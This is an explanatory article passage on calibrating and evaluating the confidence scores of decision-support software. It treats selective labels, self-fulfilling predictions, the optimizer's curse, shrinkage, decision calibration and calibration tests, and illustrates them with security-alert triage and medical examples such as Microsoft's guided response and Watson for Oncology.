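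Designers may choose to predict the decision instead of the outcome, because the decision is always recorded. The resulting score estimates how likely staff are to choose an action, not how likely the action is to succeed. In simulations modelled on a child-protection hotline, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) hid the outcome of every call that staff would have screened out. All the methods that learned from outcomes lost accuracy, while a model trained to predict staff decisions was unaffected because none of those decisions were hidden.

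For alerts, the most direct remedy is to investigate some of the dismissed ones. If the team picks 60 of the 600 at random and finds three intrusions, each represents ten, which gives an estimate of about 30 intrusions among the dismissed alerts and an overall intrusion rate of 27%. With only three intrusions found, the 95% interval for that rate is about 25% to 32%, still far narrower than 24% to 84%.

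### Advice that confirms itself

Once operators follow the software's advice, it changes the records that the software will learn from next. In the laptop example, the list showed 63.5% for isolation and 84% for watching. Suppose the analysts still isolate 90% of severe cases, where the danger is obvious, but trust the list on mild cases and stop isolating them. The next 2,000 cases look like this:

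| | Before the advice | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Logged success of isolation | 63.5% | 60% |
| Logged success of watching | 84% | 84.5% |
| Intrusions contained | 1,475 | 1,470 |

The gap between the two actions has grown from 20.5 to 24.5 points, which seems to confirm the advice, even though following it led to five more failures. Inverse weighting can't correct the new records because they contain no isolated mild laptops, so the team would have to go back to the old records. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies an even harder case, where the model's score determines whose outcomes are observed and the model's use also changes how people behave.

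van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a medical example. A hospital wants to reduce the use of radiotherapy in patients with end-stage cancer. It decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest, so patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive it. But fast-growing tumours respond *better* to radiotherapy. The patients who lose the treatment die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model now separates long from short survival even more clearly than before. A hospital that monitored only discrimination would conclude that the model was working well.

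If doctors use a risk score to treat high-risk patients and the treatment works, those patients' outcomes become more like other patients' outcomes. The score's discrimination, meaning how well it separates patients who have the outcome from those who don't, then falls, and the hospital might withdraw a useful tool as a result.

The journal version of *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* considers a simple setting in which doctors had previously treated everyone or no one. It proves that a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it doesn't change outcomes, either because patients receive the same treatment as before or because the treatment has no effect on those whose care changed.

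This result concerns forecasts that don't name an action. In the laptop records, a forecast that the team will contain 57% of severe intrusions is correct while analysts isolate the laptop in 90% of them. If analysts start isolating the laptop in all of them, the rate rises to 60% and the forecast becomes wrong because the team is doing better. The statement "isolation contains 60% of severe intrusions" stays true however many laptops they isolate, unless the intruders adapt. This is another reason to name the action when displaying a confidence score.

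A forecast that doesn't name an action is also hard to use. In an example from *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026), a model predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. Heavy treatment may help if the model learned from patients who received minimal treatment, but palliative care is probably kinder if those patients received the heaviest treatment. The paper's simulations show that one mistaken belief, such as about how past patients were treated, can make a perfectly rational user of a well-built model do worse than they would without it.

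Self-confirming advice can also hide progress. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital where patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival are refused a form of life support that oxygenates the blood outside the body. If the technology improves, the hospital won't notice, because these patients never receive it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that a prediction can obstruct learning even when it doesn't change the result. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the death still can't show whether they were right.

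*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would weaken the feedback loop, but the remaining cases wouldn't be a fair sample. Many would be patients whose doctors treated them despite a poor prediction, perhaps because the doctors saw signs of strength that the model missed.

### Randomising between near-tied actions

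Random assignment solves several of these problems. If the software sometimes chooses at random which of two actions to recommend first, and operators follow the recommendation, the team knows the propensities exactly. Unrecorded reasons can't influence the random choice, and both actions keep appearing in the records, so the team can still collect evidence against the software's usual advice. If operators sometimes override the random choice, the team has to record both that choice and the action taken, because the action then depends partly on the operators' own reasons.

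Randomising sacrifices the fewest successes when the actions look about equally good. Suppose two actions each succeed about 90% of the time, with a true difference of two percentage points. Over 1,000 cases, an even split produces ten fewer successes than always choosing the better action, and measures the difference to within about 3.7 points either way. Giving the worse action only a tenth of the cases reduces the loss to two successes but widens the margin of error to 6.2 points. Neither split would reliably detect a two-point difference, but either could show that one action was ten points worse than it looked, for instance because it was ranked first on an estimate that was too high by chance.

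But a rule that randomised only near ties would never have tested the ranking that most needed testing, because the biased list put watching 20.5 points ahead of isolation. Software that used severity would have shown 95% against 90% for mild laptops, which is close enough to test, and 60% against 30% for severe ones, which is too far apart.

The ethical objection is that the person affected receives an action chosen at random so that others can learn from the result. A patient expects the doctor's best judgment about their own case and usually hasn't agreed to take part in an experiment. Two actions can also do equally well on the measured outcome but differ in ways that matter to the person. Isolating an employee's device and resetting their credentials might contain intrusions equally often, but only isolation stops the employee from working.

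The usual defence of choosing at random is that, if nobody knows which action is better, it gives no one worse care than they could otherwise expect. Chance already plays a part, since the action often depends on which analyst is on shift, and the team learns little from that. The defence is strong for two reversible ways to protect a laptop, but much weaker when mistakes are severe or permanent, and it would be hard to accept for a choice of weapons near civilians. It also depends on the actions really being tied, and the estimates that show a tie may come from the biased records that the experiment is supposed to correct. Morimura notes that the risk of running an untested policy is one reason such trial data remain scarce.

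A *cluster randomised trial* avoids part of the objection. The journal version of the self-fulfilling prophecies paper recommends this design for medical models. The trial randomly selects which caregivers can see the model, and all caregivers still choose the treatment they think best. A security company could do the same with teams of analysts and measure whether teams with the list contain more intrusions than teams without it. This would not directly test whether isolation works 92% of the time when the screen shows 92%, because analysts in both groups would still isolate the laptops that worried them most.

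## Why the top-ranked action's score tends to be too high

Suppose the security team has solved the problem of missing outcomes by assigning actions at random and recording every result. Its estimated success rate for each action is then right on average, but the highest estimate on the list will still be too high on average.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. They studied decision analysis, in which consultants estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate, but the argument applies to any ranked list:

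1. Every estimate contains some error, because it comes from a limited number of past cases.
2. The software puts the action with the highest estimate first.
3. An action can get the highest estimate by being good or by being lucky, so the estimate in first place is more often too high than too low.

Take the plainest case, in which every action on the list truly succeeds 60% of the time. The team estimates each rate separately, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points, which is about what 24 past cases per action would give. Smith and Winkler calculated how far the highest estimate exceeds the truth on average:

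| Actions compared | Average excess, in standard deviations | Average number at the top of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 68% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 72% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 75% |

The estimates behind this table are all unbiased. With three actions, isolation's score averages about 68% when it ranks first and about 56% when it ranks second or third, so its overall average is 60%, which is the true value. An audit of isolation's scores across all ranks would therefore show no bias. But operators mostly act on the top-ranked action, where the score is on average 8 points too high.

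The effect doesn't depend on the actions being equally good. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the action at the top of the list the winner, and the action with the highest true success rate the best action (they may be the same). Then

winner's estimate − winner's true rate
≥ winner's estimate − best action's true rate
≥ best action's estimate − best action's true rate

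The first inequality holds because no action has a higher true rate than the best one, and the second because no action has a higher estimate than the winner. If the estimates are unbiased, the last line averages zero, so the first line averages zero or more. It averages more than zero if another action sometimes gets a higher estimate than the best one by chance.

Online advertising has the same problem. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) describes systems that predict how often people will click on each ad and select the ads with the highest predictions. The predictions for the selected ads are too high, which costs money because predictions affect both the bids and what advertisers pay. Fan and colleagues reduce the error by adjusting predictions for their variance, without making the ranking worse.

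### List length, noise and rarely tried actions

The excess in the top score depends on how many actions the software compared, not how many it displays. If a panel shows the best three of ten actions, the top score is inflated as much as it would be if all ten were shown. Adding weak options to the comparison increases the excess only a little, because their scores are rarely overestimated by enough to rank first.

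The excess is proportional to the noise. Four times as many past cases would halve the noise to 5 points, and the top action in the list of ten would score 68% instead of 75%.

The top score is less inflated when the actions' true success rates differ. If three actions truly succeed 50%, 60% and 70% of the time and the noise is 10 points, the best action ranks first in 73% of cases and the top score is 5.4 points too high on average. With true rates of 40%, 60% and 80%, it is 2.1 points too high. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after an error was found in their simulation. The original paper gave 2.2 and 0.5 points, and the old table still appears in Ben-Haim's notes.

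The excess is also smaller when the actions share some of their errors. If the software treats too many alerts as false alarms, it may overestimate every action's success rate by the same amount. That makes every score too high but doesn't change the ranking. With three equally good actions whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess from selection falls from 8.5 points to 6.

Unequal noise is more troublesome, because it pushes rarely tried actions to the top. Suppose three actions all truly succeed 60% of the time, but the team has tried two of them 600 times each and the third only six times. The two common actions will have observed success rates close to 60%. The rare one has a 54% chance of succeeding in at least four of its six trials, which would give it an observed rate of 67% or more. It therefore ranks first in more than half of such lists, with an average observed rate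 of 75% when it does, and nearly always ranks last in the rest. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, lists this as a known pattern in which small units fill both ends of a ranking.

Arbuzov also describes the reverse case, in which one of ten equally good options has a perfectly accurate estimate. That option ranks first only when the other nine estimates are all too low, which happens about one time in 500. A team that has carefully measured its standard response could therefore repeatedly see barely tested alternatives ranked above it.

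### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with some scepticism, by mixing it with what the team knew beforehand about actions of this kind. That prior knowledge takes the form of a distribution, the *prior*. Suppose the true success rates of such actions average 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The corrected estimate is

corrected = prior average + w × (raw estimate − prior average)

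w = (spread of true rates)² / [(spread of true rates)² + (noise)²]

With a spread of 5 points and noise of 10, w = 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2. A raw estimate of 80% becomes 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 64%. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage* because it reduces the gap between the estimate and the average, here from 20 points to 4.

An unbiased estimate can still need correcting by 16 points. "Unbiased" means that if an action's true rate is 80%, its estimates average 80%. But the operator sees an estimate of 80% and wants to know the true rate. In this population, the actions that show 80% have an average true rate of 64%, because very few actions truly succeed 80% of the time, while a great many succeed 60% of the time and are occasionally estimated at 80% by chance.

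This is also why the corrected estimates aren't too high on average, even for the top-ranked action. Each one is the average true rate of actions with the same record, and ranking them uses no information beyond the records. With ten actions from this population, the top raw estimate averages 77%, but the top-ranked action's true rate averages 63%. The top corrected estimate also averages 63%.

If every action's score is equally noisy, shrinkage lowers the top score without changing the ranking, but if some scores are noisier than others, it can change the ranking too. Suppose isolation worked in 62% of 600 cases and a credential reset worked in five of six (83%). With the same prior, isolation's estimate shrinks to 61.7% and the reset's to 61.4%, so isolation moves into first place.

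### When the prior is wrong

All of this assumes the prior is correct. The next table shows what happens to a raw score of 80% when the team's beliefs about the population are wrong. The correct value is still 64%.

| What the team believes about true rates | Corrected estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Average 60%, spread 5 points (correct) | 64% | 0 |
| Average 60%, spread 10 points | 70% | +6 points |
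| Average 75%, spread 5 points | 76% | +12 points |
| Average 45%, spread 5 points | 52% | −12 points |

Overestimating the spread leaves some of the upward bias in the corrected score. An error in the average is worse here, because four-fifths of it carries over into the corrected score.

Empirical Bayes, the usual way to get a prior, estimates it from the actions themselves. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) points out two weaknesses. With only a few actions, the estimated spread is noisy, and if one action is far better than the rest, shrinkage underestimates it. For example, the correct prior above would shrink a raw estimate of 90% to 66%, even for a new response that really does work 90% of the time. A prior also has to come from comparable actions, and it's doubtful that "isolate the laptop" and "keep watching" are comparable.

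Ben-Haim asks where these distributions would come from and proposes a method that doesn't need them. The team sets a minimum acceptable success rate, then picks the action whose estimate could be too high by the largest multiple of its uncertainty without the true rate falling below the minimum. If the minimum is 50%, isolation's 62% estimate could be too high by six times its uncertainty of 2 points, while the reset's 83% could be too high by only 1.7 times its uncertainty of 20 points, so the team picks isolation. If the minimum is 70%, the team picks the reset because isolation's estimate is already below the minimum. The team doesn't have to guess a prior, but its choice depends heavily on the minimum it sets.

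Shrinkage also doesn't correct errors that aren't random. In the biased records described earlier, the misleading 84% estimate for watching came from 1,000 cases. An estimate from that many cases has so little noise that shrinkage would barely change it, and watching would still wrongly rank first.

Shrinkage can even create such errors. Most prediction software pulls its estimates towards simple patterns where data are scarce. This is called *regularization*, and it often amounts to using a crude prior. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how it misleads a system that picks actions. To apply their argument to laptops, suppose every action is 20 points less likely to save an old laptop than a new one, and the team has isolated nearly all of its laptops. The team can't tell from its records whether age makes every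 action less successful or only makes isolation less successful. A regularized model attributes 10 points to age and 10 to the combination of age and isolation. Its predictions are right for isolated laptops, which are almost all the laptops it can be tested on. But it overestimates the chance that watching an old laptop will save it by 10 points, and therefore recommends watching for old laptops.

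The common safeguard of choosing actions with one half of the data and evaluating them with a model fitted to the other half doesn't prevent this mistake, because the second model would make it too. Assigning past actions at random doesn't prevent it either if the random rule rarely chose watching. Bastani and colleagues prove that the predicted benefit can be nonexistent even when all these safeguards are in place and the model is accurate and well calibrated on average.

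They also tested this in a simulation of refugee resettlement, in which software assigns people to cities so that more of them find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could raise total employment. After training on 33,000 simulated refugees, software of a type proposed for the real task still reported gains of around 60%. Two other types of model reported smaller false gains. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that this way of measuring gains would show them whether or not they were real, but it doesn't show that the published gains are false. The researchers behind one estimate have since measured the gains without relying on such a model.

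Studies often use the same model to choose actions and to measure how much those actions improve outcomes. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers published in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model and used it to improve decisions. Of these, 53 measured the improvement using outcomes from a model, including 35 that used the same model that had chosen the actions. Seven papers cited good calibration as a reason to trust the result.

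### Decision calibration

A jointly calibrated list would have no optimizer's curse. The scores determine which action ranks first, so the top score would be calibrated too. But checking joint calibration takes far too much data.

Decision calibration, the compromise that *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* proposed in 2021, checks the numbers only where they affect a choice. The software predicts the probability of each possible outcome, and a decision maker assigns a loss to each combination of action and outcome. A decision rule then picks the action with the lowest predicted loss. The predictions are decision calibrated for a family of losses and rules if

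average predicted loss of the actions the rule picks = average actual loss of those actions

for every loss and every rule in the family. In effect, the software's probabilities have to be right on average over the cases where a rule picks isolation, over the cases where it picks a reset, and so on. This is a direct test for the optimizer's curse, which makes the predicted loss lower than the actual one in exactly those cases.

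Within that family, the decision maker gets the "no surprises" and "no regrets" benefits of ordinary calibration. But the paper proves that calibrating only the top option's score is equivalent to decision calibration for one narrow kind of decision, in which a person either accepts the software's top answer or says "I don't know" for a fixed penalty.

The correction works in rounds. An algorithm searches for the rule whose picks have the largest prediction errors, then shifts the predictions for each group of picks by that group's average error. This changes some of the picks, so the algorithm repeats the search until no rule's picks have an error above a set tolerance. The amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes.

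The paper tested this on photographs of skin lesions, with a model that gave probabilities for seven conditions and a hospital that used them to choose whether to treat. The model identified about 90% of lesions correctly, but the hospital's actual loss was generally much greater than the predicted loss. After the correction, the two nearly matched. In a wider test with 500 randomly generated loss functions, about five rounds of correction were enough. The decisions improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that the hospital could predict its losses more accurately.

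Decision calibration is harder to check for lists of actions than for diagnoses. A lesion is the same disease whether or not anyone treats it, so a diagnosis is enough to work out the loss from both treating and not treating it. When analysts act on a laptop, the outcome shows only the loss from the action they took. If they always follow the top recommendation, their records are enough to check its predicted loss, but not to check whether another rule for choosing actions would have done better.

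*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to outcomes that are quantities. When the outcome is success or failure, the probability of success is enough to calculate any average loss. When the outcome is hours until containment, a company that can tolerate 10 hours but not 40 needs to know more than that the average is 10. The software then has to predict many features of the outcome, perhaps infinitely many.

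Tang and colleagues proved that, for a decision maker who always picks the action with the lowest predicted loss, the number of cases needed for the check grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of features. If the decision maker instead chooses more smoothly, picking near-tied actions about equally often and clearly worse ones rarely, the number of cases needed doesn't depend on the number of features. People who sometimes override a close call choose roughly this way, but software that automatically carries out the top-ranked action does not.

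### Corrections for a selected winner

Statisticians have also developed corrections for the top-ranked action's estimate, mostly for experiments that compare several treatments. Berman and colleagues show that these corrections can estimate different quantities. Suppose isolation truly works 65% of the time and a reset 60%, but the estimates are 62% and 70%, so the reset ranks first.

| Target | Calculation | Size |
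|---|---|---|
| Selective winner's curse | Winner's estimate minus its own true rate | 70 − 60 = 10 points |
| Global winner's curse | Winner's estimate minus the best action's true rate | 70 − 65 = 5 points |
| Regret | Best action's true rate minus the winner's | 65 − 60 = 5 points |

The first figure always equals the sum of the other two. The selective curse is the figure to correct in a displayed confidence, because the operator wants to know how often the recommended action works. Correcting the displayed number after the action is chosen doesn't change the regret, which measures the harm from choosing the wrong action.

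In simulations by Berman and colleagues, no method was best for every target. *Cross-fitting* was usually best for removing the selective curse when the treatments were similar. It picks the winner on one half of the data and estimates its success on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. When one treatment was much better than the other, the uncorrected estimate was best. By their measure, "much better" would mean a gap of nearly 40 percentage points for success rates around 60%. Few lists of sensible actions are likely to have a gap that large.

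Splitting the data makes the choice of action worse. If two actions differ by 10 points and each estimate has 10 points of noise when all the data is used, picking the action with the higher estimate loses 2.4 points on average compared with always picking the better action. Using half the data to pick increases the average loss to 3.1 points. One sensible approach is therefore to rank the actions using all the records and correct the displayed score separately.

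Other methods give a range for the winner's true rate. With 10 points of noise, the usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 20 points, but this is too narrow for an action selected because its estimate was high. A simple fix is to widen the intervals to cover all the candidates at once, which takes about 28 points either way for ten actions. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) narrows this range by focusing on actions close enough to have won. The resulting interval is nearly the usual one when the winner is far ahead, but when several rivals are close behind, it stays wide and extends further below the estimate than above it.

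*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), an earlier paper by Bastani and colleagues, changes how the action is chosen rather than correcting its score. It looks for decision rules that balance the estimated benefit against the chance that a later test on separate data will confirm an improvement. Such a rule may avoid rarely tried actions, whose results are the hardest to confirm, even when their estimated benefit is higher.

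## How to test displayed confidences against outcomes

A security team can test the confidence scores on its laptop list by recording outcomes and counting successes. The test can mislead if the team decides too late what counts as a success or draws conclusions from too few cases. It also covers only the actions that operators took, so it can't show how well the rejected ones would have worked.

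### The procedure

1. Fix the event and the time horizon before collecting any data. For the laptop list, success means that the team contains the intrusion within 24 hours of the alert.
2. Log every list the software produces, with the time, the software version, and each action's rank and displayed confidence. Include the options that the operator ignored or that a threshold hid, and record what the operator did.
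3. Record the outcome of each action taken, using the rule from step 1. The person who applies the rule shouldn't see the displayed confidence.
4. Group the cases by displayed confidence and plot the observed frequency of success in each group. This plot is called a *reliability diagram*.
5. Calculate the expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, with an interval around each.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for each action, rank and site, and for successive periods.

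The log should include ignored options because the team needs them to work out how operators choose. If the software saved a list only when an analyst followed it, the log would leave out cases where an experienced analyst thought the advice was wrong.

The log must also record the confidence that was on the screen when the analyst decided, because recommendations can change during an incident. Microsoft's guided response tool, for example, processes new alerts every 15 minutes and updates its recommendations as the incident develops. A confidence saved at the end of an incident may include information about how the incident turned out, which would make the software look better than it was.

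Blind judging matters most in unclear cases. Suppose the software shows 92% confidence for each of 100 laptops. The team clearly contains 80 of the intrusions, clearly fails on eight, and can't easily classify the other 12. A reviewer who sees the 92% and gives the software the benefit of the doubt will count 92 successes, exactly matching the displayed confidence. A reviewer who counts half of the unclear cases as successes will count 86.

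The team also has to wait until the full 24 hours have passed for every case. If it counts cases as analysts close them, the easy ones will come in first and the early results will look too good.

### A worked example

Suppose the team collects 500 isolations, and the software displayed one of four confidence values for each. The table gives 95% intervals for the true success rate.

| Displayed confidence | Isolations | Contained | Observed frequency | Interval | Gap |
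|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 39–78% | +5 points |
| 75% | 80 | 60 | 75% | 65–83% | 0 |
| 85% | 200 | 158 | 79% | 73–84% | −6 points |
| 95% | 200 | 170 | 85% | 79–89% | −10 points |

A reliability diagram shows displayed confidence on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. Calibrated numbers lie on the diagonal, and overconfident ones lie below it. Here the two groups on the right fall below the diagonal, and their intervals don't reach it. The group on the left is above the diagonal, but with only 20 cases its interval is so wide that the software could be overconfident there too.

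ECE weights the size of each gap by the number of cases in the group. With nₖ cases in a group, a displayed value Pₖ and an observed frequency fₖ,

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |Pₖ − fₖ| = (20 × 5 + 80 × 0 + 200 × 6 + 200 × 10) / 500 = 6.6 points

The Brier score is 0.1625. The team contained 400 of the 500 intrusions, so a screen that showed 80% for every laptop would have scored 0.160, which is slightly better. The software's confidences do separate the cases a little, but its overconfidence raises the score by more than this separation lowers it. The 95% interval for the difference of 0.0025 runs from about −0.005 to 0.010, so the team can't tell which is better.

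A common way to get an interval for ECE is to resample the cases with replacement many times and recalculate ECE each time. This needs care because resampling adds noise to what is already in the sample, which pushes ECE up. Intervals for the separate groups are easier to interpret and also show where the errors are.

### Noise that looks like miscalibration

A perfectly calibrated system will still show gaps, because a group of 20 laptops with an 80% chance of success won't always produce exactly 16 successes. On average, the observed frequency will be 7 points away from 80%. ECE ignores the direction of the gaps, so they can't cancel out, and adding more groups of 20 doesn't reduce the average. The approximate size of this false gap is

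0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true success rate and n is the number of outcomes in a group. With 1,000 outcomes and success rates near 80%, the ECE of a perfectly calibrated system therefore depends on how many groups the team uses:

| Groups | Outcomes in each | Average ECE with perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 100 | 3.2 points |
| 20 | 50 | 4.5 points |
| 50 | 20 | 7.0 points |

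If a vendor reports an ECE of 4 points without the number of cases and groups, customers learn very little, because even perfectly calibrated scores produce some ECE by chance. In the worked example, perfect calibration would have produced an ECE of about 2.3 points, so most of the observed 6.6 points is probably miscalibration.

To estimate a success rate of about 90% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, the team needs about 140 outcomes. The usual formula is n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d², where p is the success rate and d is the margin of error. A margin of 2 points requires about 860 outcomes. Each displayed value needs its own sample, so a list with five commonly displayed values near 90% would need five times as many outcomes.

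High claims take longer to support. The team may want to show, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is at least as high as the one claimed:

| Claimed success rate | Outcomes needed with no failures | Outcomes needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The 299 comes from 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%, so if the true rate were 99% or lower, a run of 299 successes would happen at most one time in 20. A system that succeeds exactly 99% of the time will therefore nearly always fail the test. Even one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 cases. If a team isolates 25 laptops a week and a tenth of those recommendations show 99%, collecting 299 outcomes will take more than two years, and the software will probably have changed by then.

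These counts assume independent outcomes, but one intruder often breaks into several laptops at once, and the team is likely to save all of them or none. If each intrusion affects five laptops whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the team needs three times as many laptops, or about 420 instead of 140. When the team redraws cases to calculate an interval, it should redraw whole intrusions.

### Groups, corrections and formal tests

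Using a few large groups reduces the noise but can hide real errors. Suppose laptops marked 82% succeed 90% of the time, and an equal number marked 88% succeed 80% of the time. In a single group for 80–90%, the average confidence and the observed frequency are both 85%, even though each displayed confidence is off by 8 points.

Analysts can make the groups equally wide or give each the same number of cases. Equal widths are easier to read, but displayed confidences often cluster near the top of the scale, which leaves the lower groups nearly empty. Equal counts avoid this, but one group may then cover confidences from 40% to 75%.

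*Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) uses isotonic regression to choose the groups from the data. It merges neighbouring scores when the higher score has the lower success rate, so two analysts with the same data get the same diagram. In the worked example, the frequencies already rise from 60% to 85%, so nothing would merge. The method assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of success. This is usually reasonable, but it is false for the 82% and 88% laptops, and the method would merge them and hide the error again.

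Other methods correct the noise directly. A *debiased* estimator subtracts the part of each squared gap that chance alone would produce:

corrected squared gap = (Pₖ − fₖ)² − fₖ(1 − fₖ)/(nₖ − 1)

In the worked example, this lowers the average squared gap from 0.0055 to 0.0041, so its square root falls from 7.4 to 6.4 percentage points. The 7.4 figure is higher than the ECE because squaring gives more weight to large gaps. For a perfectly calibrated system, the corrected squared gap averages zero, so it is sometimes negative. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) analysed an estimator of this kind and found that it needs fewer cases than the uncorrected one. They also showed that grouping makes the error look smaller than it is when software can display any value on the scale. The correction removes noise but doesn't recover errors that cancelled within a group.

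To test formally whether a calibrated system could plausibly have produced the results, the team can simulate one. It gives each of the 500 laptops a random outcome, with a chance of success equal to its displayed confidence, and calculates the ECE. It repeats this several thousand times and counts how often the simulated ECE reaches 6.6 points, which in this case is almost never. A simpler check compares totals. The displayed confidences imply 431 successes, and a calibrated system would fall short of that by 31 or more less than once in 10,000 tests. But this check would miss a system that was overconfident about half of the laptops and underconfident about the rest.

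*T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2023) builds a test on a debiased estimate of calibration error and proves that the test detects errors about as small as any test can. It also proves that no test can reliably detect miscalibration from a finite number of cases if the true success rate can jump up and down between very similar displayed values.

Passing a test with few cases is only weak evidence that the displayed confidences are accurate. If the software shows 80% for 20 laptops and the true rate is 70%, a standard one-sided test will detect the error only 23% of the time. With 50,000 cases, a test will usually detect an error of half a percentage point, which would hardly ever change a decision. A useful report therefore gives the size of the error and its interval as well as the test result.

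### Actions, ranks, sites and dates

Checking each action, rank, site and period separately leaves few outcomes in each group. Three actions, two ranks (first place or lower), ten sites and four quarters make 240 combinations. With 4,800 outcomes, each combination would have 20 on average, and even a perfectly calibrated system would typically show a gap of about 7 points in each by chance if success rates were near 80%. Testing all 240 at the usual 5% level would also produce about 12 false alarms. Choosing a few comparisons in advance and checking any other apparent gaps on new data is better.

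Top-ranked recommendations need a separate check because an action is more likely to rank first when the software overestimates its chance of success. Results for lower ranks are harder to interpret because most come from cases in which an analyst had a reason to reject the top recommendation. If second-ranked resets succeed at a higher rate than their displayed confidence, the software may be underrating resets, or analysts may be good at spotting when a reset will work.

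Calibration can also change over time, a problem known as *drift*. Suppose the team isolates 25 laptops a week, each marked 90%, and intruders learn a trick that cuts the true success rate to 80%. The team should then expect 20 successes a week instead of 22.5, a difference that could easily be chance. Over eight weeks, it should expect about 160 instead of 180, a gap of nearly five standard deviations. Keeping a running total of successes minus the sum of the displayed probabilities will therefore reveal a moderate drift sooner than judging each week separately.

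A shortfall alone doesn't show whether the software changed, the intruders adapted, or the company cut its night staff and left isolated laptops waiting longer for investigation. The software can change often. Freitas and Gharib report that Microsoft retrains its guided response models every week and accepts a new version if its quality stays within a few percentage points of the old one. Because customers keep adding new security products and detection rules, Microsoft doesn't require each version to improve. A calibration report for such a system needs to state the model version and the date.

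### Microsoft's guided response: agreement with analysts

Testing whether an action worked takes time, so developers often test whether experts agree with it instead. Most of Microsoft's published results measure this kind of agreement. For example, the 99% precision of its action models measures agreement with the same customers whose past choices the models learned from.

The test was easier than the 99% suggests. It covered only alerts for which someone had recorded one of three actions: containing a user account, isolating a device or stopping a virtual machine. In the largest region, always answering "contain the account" would have matched 86% of the records. Analysts take no action on most alerts, and the test left those out, so it couldn't measure how often the tool would recommend isolating a laptop unnecessarily.

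Freitas and Gharib give the models' recall as 62% in the paper's introduction but call the same figure coverage in the results section, where it appears to mean the share of cases for which the tool has a recommendation. They explain that the figure is limited because many alerts lead to no action or need one that isn't among the three. On the recorded actions, recall was at least 99% in every region with results.

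Microsoft's tool also gives triage advice, which classifies an incident as a real attack, a false alarm or a harmless but genuine event. The tool shows this advice only if it passes a "precision threshold of 0.9", which Microsoft sets so that the advice is correct 90% of the time. Advice that passes the threshold covers 41% of incidents. The tool also filters its recommended actions at 0.9.

A threshold like this probably controls average accuracy, not the accuracy of each recommendation. For example, 800 recommendations that are right 95% of the time and 200 just above the cut-off that are right 70% of the time also average 90%. The paper doesn't report how often the advice was right at each confidence level, so it doesn't test calibration.

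An error rate also depends on its denominator. Freitas and Gharib report that in one region the tool rarely graded a real attack as something else, and give a rate of 2.4%. That is 220 mistakes among all 9,160 incidents. Only 1,149 of the incidents were real attacks, so the tool misgraded 19% of them. These figures come from the version without the 0.9 filter, and the filtered advice may do better. Incidents counted as real attacks if customers' analysts had graded them that way. Most of the tool's errors involved the category for harmless but genuine events, which Freitas and Gharib attribute mainly to security teams defining it differently. Changing the software can't make those definitions consistent.

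A later Microsoft study, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), measured how quickly organisations resolved incidents in live use. It compared 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot, which includes guided response, with 88 similar ones that had not. There was no clear difference in the first two months after adoption. In the third month, adopters resolved incidents about 30% faster relative to the comparison group, but this estimate only just reached statistical significance.

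Bono and colleagues warn that adopters may have differed in other ways, such as having just received a bigger budget. The study also can't separate the effect of guided response from that of Copilot's other features, such as its incident summaries. It doesn't show whether the analysts' decisions were right either, since an analyst who wrongly dismisses an alert quickly also lowers the average time.

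### Watson for Oncology

Agreement was also the main evidence for Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals in the 2010s. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center helped train it. It sorted cancer treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

*Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson with a panel of specialists in Bengaluru, India, on 638 breast cancers. It reported concordance in 93% of cases, meaning that the panel's treatment was in either of Watson's top two categories. Watson's first choice could therefore still differ from the panel's. The panel reviewed the cases where they had disagreed again, without knowing Watson's advice, because some treatments and guidelines had changed since its original decisions.

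The study did not measure whether patients lived longer on the recommended treatments. The 7% of cases in which Watson and the panel disagreed would be the most interesting, because either could have been right. In 2018, the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations by Watson, and high agreement with doctors at one hospital doesn't rule out such errors.

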